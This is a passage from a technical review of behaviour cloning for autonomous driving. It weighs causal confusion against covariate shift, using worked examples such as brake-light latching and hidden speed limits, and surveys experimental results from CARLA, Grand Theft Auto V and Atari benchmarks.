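De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that causal confusion often explains why cloned policies fail once they drive. Spencer and colleagues replied that the real problem is covariate shift. They are largely right when the policy's inputs include everything the expert responded to, but their argument fails when the expert saw something the policy can't see, which is common in driving.

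### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road. Network A learns to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the brake has been applied. Network B can't use the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians. Network A drives worse despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

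The paper generalises the example with a causal graph. Let $X^t$ be the policy's inputs at time $t$, $A^t$ the expert's action, and $Z^t$ the previous inputs and action. $Z^t$ influences every input in $X^t$, because where the car was and what the driver did determine the car's current position, speed and lights. Some of those inputs, such as the pedestrian, influence $A^t$. The paper calls the inputs that don't, such as the brake light, nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still predict $A^t$ because it shares a history with the real causes. For example, if the brake light is on because the driver braked for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the pedestrian is probably still in the road and the driver is probably still braking.

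This correlation also holds in held-out test recordings, since the same kind of expert drove them. It can break once the policy drives, because the policy's own actions then produce $Z^t$. A pedestrian is still a reason to brake, but the brake light now shows only what the policy just did. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy must rely solely on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to the shift.

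### Observing an input and setting it

The formal version of this argument compares two probabilities. The first, $p(a \mid x)$, is how often the expert took action $a$ in the recorded moments when the input was $x$. The second, $p(a \mid do(x))$, is how often the expert would take action $a$ if someone intervened to set the input to $x$.

Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes for two seconds at a time, once every 20 seconds. Each 20-second cycle then has 200 decisions, of which 20 are to brake. The brake light comes on one decision after the pedal goes down and goes off one decision after it comes up. Of the 20 decisions made with the light on, 19 are to keep braking, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is 95%. Of the 180 made with the light off, one is to start braking, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light off})$ is about 0.6%.

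Suppose a mechanic rewires the bulb so that it comes on at random. The driver ignores it and brakes 10% of the time as before, so $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ and $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light off}))$ are both 10%. With the original wiring, the light is an excellent predictor of braking but has no effect on it. A network that saw only the light under that wiring and always chose the likelier action would never start braking, and if something else applied the brake, the network would never release it.

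De Haan and colleagues show why a standard test for identifying causes from recordings alone often fails. The test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once $Z^t$ is known. They tried it on MountainCar, a benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with the previous action added as a nuisance input. The two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance input shared 0.65. Given $Z^t$, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected all of them as causes. This happens because the car's previous state and action determine its present state, so the present state adds no further information. Much of what a driving policy observes follows from the recent past in the same way.

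With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. The paper's remedy is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. It then finds which subset to ignore, either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the different versions act and comparing their total reward. Both methods require data beyond the original recordings.

### Why copying the last action scores well

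The most important nuisance variable in driving is the driver's own previous action. A policy that relies on it may keep repeating that action, which is called latching. Spencer and colleagues cite earlier reports of the problem in steering and braking, and of a similar link between speed and acceleration.

A cloned policy can achieve a low error rate by repeating the last action. Suppose an expert drives for 100 seconds and switches between throttle and brake every five seconds. Repeating the last action is wrong only at the switches, of which there are about 20. Dividing the same drive into shorter time steps increases the number of decisions but not the number of switches, so the error rate falls.

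| Decisions per second | Decisions in 100 seconds | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 20 | 99.6% |

Every row has the same driving and the same important moments. If the rule controlled the car, it would never start the car from rest or bring it to a stop. Its throttle and brake commands would match the expert's only half the time.

Shorter time steps also make copying the previous action more competitive with reading the road. Suppose a network could learn to read the road well enough to choose correctly 95% of the time, however many decisions it makes per second. Copying is correct 90% of the time at two decisions a second, which is worse than reading the road, but 98% of the time at ten, which is better. A network that combined the two could be more accurate than either alone, but once it copies, the most it can gain from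 learning when to change falls from 10 percentage points to 2. Because the training loss is averaged over decisions, the pressure to learn those changes falls too.

This calculation describes an incentive and doesn't predict what a given network will learn. Real steering and throttle are continuous, and a developer can give more weight to moments when the action changes. Withholding the previous action isn't enough either because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, past actions also reach the policy indirectly through their effect on the car's state. Speed or a few earlier camera frames may reveal the pedal position nearly as well as a direct reading.

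### The case for calling it covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a car approaching a yellow light. The human driver may consider the timing of the light, pedestrians and their own previous action. The policy learns that the previous action nearly always predicts the next one. When it brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input to its next decision, so it brakes again.

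Their objection is to the word "confounder". In the technical sense, inputs and actions are confounded if $p(a \mid x)$ differs from $p(a \mid do(x))$. In the graph above, the policy observes all the inputs through which $Z^t$ affects the expert's action, so the two probabilities are the same for the full set of inputs. The brake-light numbers differ only because they leave out the pedestrian. The driver brakes when a pedestrian is in the road and not otherwise, whether the light is on or off. Cloning would learn exactly this rule with unlimited data, every combination of inputs represented and a flexible enough network. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to limited data or an unsuitable model, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs.

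They also cloned experts on standard control benchmarks with and without the previous action as an input. In MountainCar, the average reward (higher is better) was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it. For two simulated walking robots, the averages were lower with it, at 4,451 against 5,349 for Walker2d and 2,919 against 3,353 for Ant. These two drops are weak evidence of harm because the results varied so much between runs. The results do suggest that a previous-action input need not be disastrous when training is careful.

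The mathematical point is correct, but some of its conditions are easier to meet than others, and having enough data may be the easiest. If the action changed every five seconds, the 1,282 hours in nuPlan would contain about 920,000 changes, each a counterexample to pure copying. If a network trained on that much driving still latches, a shortage of such examples is unlikely to be the cause, but the model or the loss weighting may be.

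Coverage is much harder to achieve. A policy that has braked for no reason may end up stationary on a clear road with traffic flowing past. Careful human drivers almost never get into that position, so the recordings barely constrain what the policy does there. "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake for pedestrians, and stay put once stopped in moving traffic" could fit the data equally well. Where $x$ never occurs, $p(a \mid x)$ is undefined, but $p(a \mid do(x))$ still describes what the driver would do if someone put the car there. The causal account is useful here because it defines which of the two rules should carry over, even though the recordings can't determine which one it is.

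That account is incomplete, because a policy can use only true causes, such as lane position, and still respond wrongly to values that the recordings don't cover. Using the right inputs protects the policy when a correlation breaks, but the recordings still lack examples of recovery.

So when the inputs are complete, causal confusion is best regarded as a form of covariate shift in which the policy depends on an input whose relationship to the right action changes once the policy is driving. A separate name is still useful because causal confusion has a possible remedy, removing or masking the input, that would not help a policy that merely lacks examples of recovery. The two camps' methods are also more alike than their terms. The remedy that Spencer and colleagues propose uses a simulator to find which situations the policy reaches and then reweights the expert's examples to match, so it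 too needs more than recordings.

### When the expert saw something the policy cannot

Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden confounder would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for cloning assume the imitator observes what the expert observed. Driving data often violates this assumption. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives as examples a purely visual dataset, which omits the horns the driver heard, and a car without side cameras.

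*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives another example. A human chooses a speed partly from the speed limit, which the dataset doesn't record. The clone learns an average speed over roads with different limits, which may be dangerously fast on a winding road and slow enough to cause a jam on a motorway. In heavy traffic, however, the cars ahead determine the human's speed regardless of the limit, so the clone can match the expert. Denser traffic can thus remove a hidden confounder. It can presumably also add some, for instance when other vehicles block the cameras' view of a pedestrian the driver saw earlier.

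A policy might infer the missing speed limit from the car's own speed. This works well in the recordings, because the human who chose the speed knew the limit. When the policy drives, the speed reflects the policy's own earlier actions. If the car drifts up to 70 in a 50 zone, its speed looks like that of a human who knew the limit was 70.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats the pick as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The correct calculation treats the model's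 own action as an intervention, written $do$, which carries no information about where the prize was.

A longer version shows how the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. There are five levers, and the expert, who knows which is best, pulls that one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3, which isn't the best, and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely from a bad lever as from the best one, so the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other lever, should fall to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Together, the pull and the failure multiply the odds by $6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$, so the model becomes more confident in lever 3 each time it fails.

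Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating past actions. When the model treated its own pulls as the expert's, it settled on a wrong lever in two runs, once choosing lever 3 for 19 of the 20 pulls. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three runs.

The outcome depends on which kind of evidence is stronger. If the payouts were 90% and 10%, a failure would cut the odds to a ninth, the net factor would be two thirds, and the model would tend to abandon a bad lever. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 steps over a range of settings. They found sharp boundaries between settings where cloning eventually matched the expert and settings where it repeated its first random choice forever and was right one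 time in five. A learner that correctly treated its past actions as its own matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Cloning also worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because a fallible expert's choice is weaker evidence about which lever is best.

Ortega and colleagues state that this bias remains however much data there is and however expressive the model. If the policy departs from a recorded drive, the rest of that recording doesn't show what the policy's action would have led to. Another recording that begins with that action may come from a driver who had different information. The bias disappears if there is no hidden variable, and may be negligible if the observations soon reveal the variable's value. For example, a policy that regularly sees speed-limit signs has little need to guess the limit from its own speed.

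The length of the drive matters here too. Swamy and colleagues study cases in which the hidden fact stays fixed and a learner could work it out over time. Their bound on the average loss per step depends on the error that remains in the long run when the policy is trained on its own behaviour, but on the sum of all errors from the beginning when it is cloned. They prove that the loss from cloning is that large in some problems. A clone's mistakes in the first few seconds may therefore never average out, even if the expert could easily have recovered from them.

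### Evidence that the failures come apart

The most direct driving evidence on information hidden from the student comes from Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*. In CARLA, the driving simulator they used, a scripted expert usually supplies the demonstrations. That expert reads the positions and speeds of road users from the simulator, including those the student's cameras can't see, so the student sees it brake for no visible reason. They rewrote the expert to react only to road users and traffic lights within the student's view, and to drive more cautiously where the student's perception is poor. They kept the student's architecture and the amount of data the same.

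The student's driving score, out of 100, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The expert's score hardly changed. The short routes left little room for improvement, so the raw gains don't show that hidden information does far more harm on long drives. As a share of the gap to the original expert, the gain was about 23% on the long routes and 10% on the short ones. The score also shrinks with every infraction, so a constant rate of mistakes lowers it more on a longer route. Because the new expert was more cautious as well as less privileged, the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of hidden information. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding error and similar limits of cloning, though they didn't measure that share. Developers who clone human drivers can't rewrite the expert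 in this way.

Some disturbances are hidden from the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, model the recorded action as the expert's intended action plus noise that also affects the state. Imagine ruts that pull the steering wheel to the right for a second or two. The car moves right of centre while the recorded wheel angle is still too far to the right. A clone learns to correct such deviations too weakly, or even to steer further right. In symbols, with $h_t$ for the history up to now and $u_t$ for the noise, cloning estimates

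$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t]$$

where $\pi_h$ is the best achievable imitation. The last term is not zero, because the history contains traces of the noise.

Their solution uses history from $k$ steps back as an instrumental variable, which is a variable related to the present state but not to the present noise. They look for a policy whose errors average to zero given that older history. This works if the noise simply adds to the action and fades within $k$ steps, but the larger $k$ has to be, the more weakly the older history is related to the present state. They tested the method on a toy pricing problem and simulated robots, so its value for driving is unknown.

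A robot experiment separates causal confusion from compounding error more cleanly than any of the driving work. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot in windy mazes. The policy couldn't sense which way the robot faced, but it had a compass that the wind disturbed. The compass readings correlated with the expert's turns during training, and the wind was then changed for the test. Cloning with every available input succeeded in 0% of runs. Without the compass, it succeeded in 77.9% of runs in the medium maze and 39.8% in the large maze, compared with 87.6% and 55.9% for the expert.

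Removing the misleading input fixed one failure, but another remained. The clone's success rate fell from 89% of the expert's to 71% as the length of a successful run grew from about 300 steps to about 700, and in the large maze the robot visibly followed the expert's path before drifting away from it. The clone's success rate was only 31% of the expert's for a humanoid robot whose runs took more than 1,000 steps, but that test changed the robot's body as well as the run length. In a still larger humanoid maze, the relative rate is uninformative because the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs and the clone in 8%.

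The experiment also shows that causal confusion can cause failures without feedback from the policy's own mistakes, because here the experimenters changed the wind. Three other imitation methods did about as well with the compass as without it while the wind kept its training pattern, but failed when the pattern changed. Testing only in familiar conditions would have missed the problem, even with the policy in control. These results depended on Tagor and colleagues knowing the causal graph, which they had built themselves, and nobody has such a graph for a camera image of a street.

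### How one failure feeds the other

The two failures are likely to occur together on the road. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and starts braking for no reason once in 1,000 decisions. If each decision is independent of the last, needless braking takes up 0.1% of the drive. If the policy instead has a 98% chance of continuing any braking at each decision, each episode lasts 50 decisions on average, or five seconds, and needless braking takes up nearly 5% of the drive, even though it starts at the same rate.

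Five seconds is also long enough to change the situation, since a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in 3.3 seconds. The car is then stationary in moving traffic, where the policy has few training examples, so latching has led to the kind of unfamiliar situation in which errors compound. The policy may also have learned to treat low speed as a cue to stay stopped, which is known as the inertia problem.

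In the earlier bounds, latching raises the recovery time $k$ from one decision to about 50, and the bound $kT\epsilon$ rises in proportion. If the policy never releases the brake, it has no recovery time and only the quadratic bound applies. Whether a latched policy eventually does so therefore matters more for long drives than how often it latches.

Drift can in turn expose causal confusion. Nguyen and colleagues studied policies that receive a target point, a position further along the route. In training the car is always on its route, so steering towards the target is nearly the same as steering correctly. Once the car has drifted, the two can differ. When the target was in an adjacent lane, the policy steered hard towards it and ignored obstacles and other traffic.

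But the habit also pulled a drifting car back to its route. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the network and its navigation inputs to weaken the habit, infractions generally fell but departures from the route became more common. A shortcut can therefore limit compounding error, and removing it may leave drift that it had been correcting.

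## Experiments that add or remove information

If a policy relies on a misleading input, removing that input should make it drive better, even if it then predicts the recorded driver's actions less accurately. Several groups have tested this by training the same network on the same recordings, with and without an input that reveals the driver's previous action. Adding only the previous action often makes the policy drive worse. Adding a history of earlier observations can improve or worsen driving, because the history also contains information needed for driving, such as the speed of the car ahead.

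### Adding the previous action

In the cleanest experiment of this kind, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input on tasks that cloning could already do. The tasks were MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they appended the previous action to the policy's list of input numbers. The comparison policy received random noise in its place, so both networks had the same number of inputs. In the Atari games, they showed the previous action as a small digit on the screen.

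Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out recordings of the expert. Policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy whose input included the digit had a lower held-out loss but also a lower game score, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the result. Spencer and colleagues' argument that limited data causes the problem fits the cases where extra demonstrations closed the gap, but fits less well where the gap remained.

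In Pong, the score display is also a misleading input. According to *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), a policy cloned from ordinary Pong images relied partly on the score and played poorly when it was masked. A policy trained with the score masked played well whether or not the score was visible.

### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy from de Haan and colleagues, a network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, works as follows. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones, one for each input. During training a random $G$ blanks out the inputs marked zero, and the network $f_\phi$ receives both the masked inputs and $G$ itself. Training minimises

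$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G]),\, A\big)\big]$$

where $X \odot G$ is the masked input, $A$ is the expert's action and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for getting it wrong. Afterwards, each choice of $G$ gives a policy that uses only the chosen inputs.

The next step is to find the best $G$. The 30 numbers that encode a Pong screen have about a billion subsets, too many to try, so De Haan and colleagues assume that each input changes a policy's score by a fixed amount. This leaves only 30 weights to estimate. They pick a subset, run the policy that uses it for one episode, record the total reward and refit the weights by linear regression, favouring the more promising inputs in the next pick. When an expert is available, they can instead run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.

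On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. Expert queries recovered part of it. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, trial episodes recovered all of the lost reward in Pong and UpNDown and some of it in Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on these games.

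The method needs each input to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The method also did poorly in later tests on harder tasks. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, gave it 100 interactions with each of four simulated robots, and it scored below plain cloning on all four. In the object-aware paper's tests on 27 Atari games, the method without trial episodes averaged 71.7% of the human score, against 73.2% for plain cloning. Trial episodes improved it only slightly. A street scene would presumably be even harder to divide into separate causes.

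### Past motion in a driving game

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) cloned the built-in autopilot of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames. Their network received the front camera image and a bird's-eye drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. Some versions of the drawing also included the car's own recent path or a coarse road map. Wang and colleagues regularly disturbed the autopilot and kept its corrections in the data to provide examples of recovery.

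Each policy drove ten times at each of eight unfamiliar locations, for about ten minutes of game time per drive. The autopilot intervened if the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds.

| Orientation of the drawing | Extra input | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | None | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
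| Direction of travel | Past motion | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| North up | None | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up | Past motion | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The paper calls the held-out loss "perplexity", but defines it as the negative log likelihood of the autopilot's actions. By that definition, the fall from 0.989 to 0.834 means the policy's typical probability for the autopilot's action rose from about 37% to 43%. Adding past motion therefore improved the policy's predictions of the autopilot but made its driving worse. Results varied a lot (the collision rate of 6.49 had a standard deviation of 5.72), but all three driving measures got worse in both orientations.

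The distances have no stated unit. If they are in metres, 268.95 metres between interventions would mean about 0.37 interventions per 100 metres, not 1.30. Averaging the rates of separate drives could explain some of the discrepancy, because a few short, bad drives can raise the average a lot. The comparison between policies is safer to use than the absolute figures.

De Haan and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence of causal confusion, but the road map result is a reason for some caution. A map doesn't reveal the previous action, yet adding one to the direction-of-travel drawing also more than doubled the rate of interventions. So an extra input can hurt driving for other reasons, and copying may not explain all the harm from past motion. However, the map didn't improve the held-out loss in that orientation, whereas a copying policy would predict better while driving worse.

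### Keeping history without copying

Leaving out the past is the simplest way to prevent a policy from copying past actions, but a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues therefore looked for a way to keep the history. In 2020 they removed velocities from six simulated robot tasks, so that a policy needed two consecutive observations to work out speed. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the squared prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of that for the expert.

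Even so, adding history raised the reward in five of the six tasks, so a policy can benefit from history and still copy too much.

Their method divides the policy into an encoder, which summarises the observations, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from the summary, and training penalises the encoder when the adversary succeeds. Consecutive actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to choose the current one. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder has to remove only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't provide. Adding noise to the summary discourages the encoder from including unnecessary information.

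The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, a two-legged robot. A version without the noise reached 683 in Hopper, more than twice the reward of plain cloning, although its error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times larger. Choosing between these two policies by held-out error would therefore have favoured the worse one. But Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not significant when the input was images.

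In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler method for images, giving more weight to moments when the expert's action changes. They reason that cloning favours copying if these moments are rarer than the errors of a policy that drives well. In the earlier example with ten decisions a second, copying was wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions, all of them changes of action, and reading the road was wrong in 50. If each change counted five times, copying would have a weighted error of $100/1080$, or about 9%, and would no longer be the better choice.

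To find these moments, or keyframes, they trained a small network to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, and gave extra weight to the examples it predicted worst. They tested the method on the dense setting of NoCrash, the CARLA benchmark. The first two columns of results below are theirs and give the percentage of successful drives. The last column is from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which used the same benchmark.

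| Policy | Own speed given, 2021 | Own speed withheld, 2021 | Own speed withheld, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Plain history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| History with the adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| History with keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| History with DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| History with residual prediction | – | – | 52.0 |

When the policy received the car's speed as an input, adding earlier images lowered the success rate from 42.7% to 33.0%, and keyframe weighting only restored it. Without the speed input, the same images raised the success rate from 9.2% to 25.7%, and keyframe weighting raised it further. Wen and colleagues conclude that earlier images helped in this benchmark mainly by revealing the car's own speed. They note that the training data came largely from light traffic. Earlier images might help more in heavier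 traffic, where the policy also has to estimate how other vehicles are moving.

The loss from adding history is somewhat uncertain, because the success rate of the current-image policies had a standard deviation of almost nine points. Comparing methods across papers can also be misleading. In the last two columns, plain history scored 8.4 points higher in the later study than in the earlier one, which is more than the 7.8 points that keyframe weighting gained in the later study.

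Because CARLA's expert is a program, Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in situations that the policies reached by themselves. With speed withheld, keyframe weighting reduced the squared error in those situations from 0.40 to 0.16. When the weights were too large, however, the policy sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that errors in the recorded actions can look like keyframes and receive extra weight. Randomly hiding past observations during training, as was done with past motion for the ChauffeurNet driving policy, made almost no difference in these tests.

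### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues split the policy into two networks. A memory network receives the current image and the six before it, and learns to predict only the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. A policy network then chooses the action from the current image and a summary $m_t$ from the memory network. The memory network isn't trained on errors in the final action, so it can't learn to reduce them by passing on the previous action.

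If the driver holds the throttle steady for five seconds, the change is zero at every step, and knowing the throttle position is of little help in predicting it. The memory network therefore has to look for events that make the driver do something different. Chuang and colleagues justify this with the inequality

$$I(m_t;\, a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

The left side measures how much information the summary adds about the current action when the previous action is already known. On the right, $H$ measures uncertainty, and only the last term depends on the network. Predicting the change more accurately makes that term smaller, which raises the lower bound on the left side. The inequality still allows the summary to contain information about the previous action.

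In dense traffic, the method succeeded on 52.0 of 100 drives, compared with 34.1 for the plain-history policy. Many of the plain-history policy's failures came from the inertia problem, after the car had stopped for an obstacle.

Chuang and colleagues then tested for copying by changing the inputs to the trained policies. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. The plain-history policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of these cases, although nothing in the scene required it, compared with 23.0% with keyframe weighting and 16.2% with residual prediction. This is more direct evidence of copying than a success rate, because only the earlier images changed.

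One of their control experiments complicates the explanation. They retrained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have produced the most misleading summary possible. The policy still succeeded on 47.0 of 100 drives, keeping about 13 of the 18 points gained over plain history. The exact share is uncertain because each version had only three training runs, but much of the gain seems to come from giving the current image its own network.

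### Methods that don't single out the previous action

Object-aware regularisation is meant to prevent a policy from depending too much on any one object. A network first learns to assign each image patch one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar things tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, which blanks out every patch with that code. If all the patches showing the previous action disappear together half the time, the policy has to learn to act without them.

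On 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, the method raised the average score from 73.2% of the human score to 105.6%. The median rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so large improvements in a few games account for much of the higher average. In CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, the method raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with other traffic. It also helped in Atari games when the previous action was not drawn on the screen. Causal confusion may occur naturally in those games, as the score display in Pong suggests, or the method may simply reduce overfitting.

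In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tried to select the causes of a driver's speed explicitly. They compressed a drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers and kept only those whose past values helped predict the car's speed. Two numbers remained, both related to the car in front, and a separate network used them to set the speed.

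Samsami and colleagues tested a method that selects causes from 128 numbers. In 100 CARLA tasks, 20% ended in a collision or a permanent stop, compared with 65% for an existing imitation method. Permanent stops alone fell from 40% to 6%. A version that kept all 128 numbers failed in 22% of tasks, so selecting causes made little difference there. Most of the improvement must have come from the rest of the design, perhaps because a drawing of other vehicles reveals little about the car's own previous action. Selection mattered more after the researchers adapted both versions to a new town with 100 examples, where the failure rate was 29% with selection and 38% without it.

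### Labels that contain the future

The recorded actions that a policy copies can also mislead it. Many driving policies learn to predict the expert's path over the next few seconds. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the policy predicts two seconds ahead. In the last two seconds of the wait, the path it must predict already includes the car moving off, although the light is still red. About 7% of the red-light examples therefore teach the policy to start moving, and these may be indistinguishable from the rest in the current image.

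Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, correct these examples before training. Their software finds moments when a light turns green, or when a stationary car switches from braking to accelerating. For a fixed period before each moment, it replaces the recorded path with a stationary one and the recorded action with full braking.

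In ten closed-loop test scenarios in a simulator, the average driving score rose 19%, from 72.99 to 87.18. The score rose in every scenario, but Chang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that the old labels did harm, but weaker evidence that the policy had been relying on the wrong input, because the policy's inputs stayed the same.

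Chang and colleagues' model does use history. It receives a current and an earlier image from each of five cameras, along with two seconds of the car's own linear and angular velocity. This is similar to the input that made driving worse in Grand Theft Auto V. They didn't train a version without history, so it is unclear whether history helps their model. The CARLA results suggest that this depends on what else the policy receives and on how its training discourages copying.

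### A shortcut that hides drift

A shortcut can also make a policy drive better. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering towards target points pulled a drifting car back to its route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why recent CARLA policies finished long routes even though their developers had done little to prevent compounding errors. These policies receive target points, which lie in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. Jaeger and colleagues retrained one of the policies, TransFuser, with simple commands such as "turn right" instead of target points, and tested both versions on routes of about 1.5 kilometres in towns absent from the training data.

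On average, the car completed 56% of the route with commands and 84% with target points. It took a wrong turn or got more than 30 metres from the lane 0.86 times per kilometre with commands, and never with target points.

When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane to see how the policy recovered, the predicted path headed for the nearest target point. At the expert's normal speed of 29 kilometres per hour, the car passes a target point about every four seconds, so steering errors have little time to build up between points. In terms of the earlier bounds, the target points shorten the effective horizon. Testing with them can therefore make a cloned policy look much less prone to compounding error than it would be without them.

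When the next target point is around a corner, the policy may steer straight for it, cutting the turn and crossing into the opposite lane. Small deviations also remained common. The policy with target points never strayed by the 30-metre measure, but it hit a stationary object, such as a pole beside the road, about once per kilometre. Its overall driving score was only 39, compared with 32 for the version given commands, and both scores had standard deviations of eight or nine points.

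Jaeger and colleagues trace the corner-cutting partly to a step in the network that averages features over the whole scene, which discards information about where things are. Replacing it with a component that keeps this information cut collisions with stationary objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data, much as Pomerleau had done, reduced them to 0.10. In the version with commands, shifted views did not improve route completion (54% with them, 56% without). Extra views seem to help with small steering errors but not to replace the guidance from target points. That guidance depends on an accurate map and accurate positioning, both of which CARLA supplies perfectly.

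### What changing an input can identify

Retraining a network without an input can show that the input made driving worse, but not what the policy was doing when it failed. The frozen-history test gives better evidence of that because it changes the input to a policy that is already trained. But it uses recorded moments, before the policy's own errors have had time to grow, so it can detect copying but can't measure how much errors compound as a result.

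These experiments also can't show that the harm grows with route length. A policy that never restarts after its first red light fails on a short route as well as a long one. In the Grand Theft Auto tests, the autopilot rescued the car whenever it got stuck, so the results are averages over many short stretches of driving. A proper test would train policies with and without history and score both at several route lengths.

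Chuang and colleagues partly tested the effect of traffic density by running the same policies in regular and dense traffic. Compared with plain history, residual prediction added 11 successes per 100 drives in regular traffic and 18 in dense traffic, which suggests that copying does more harm when there are more road users. But plain history also failed more often in dense traffic, and residual prediction eliminated 27% of those failures, compared with 33% in regular traffic. By that measure, copying was no more important in dense traffic.

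## How errors grow with the length of a drive and the replanning rate

On recorded highway traffic, behaviour cloning imitates human drivers better than a rival method for about two seconds and worse after that, as expected if its errors compound. In some tests, a car that replans every two seconds collides less often than one that replans every half second or every six seconds.

### Error curves on the highway

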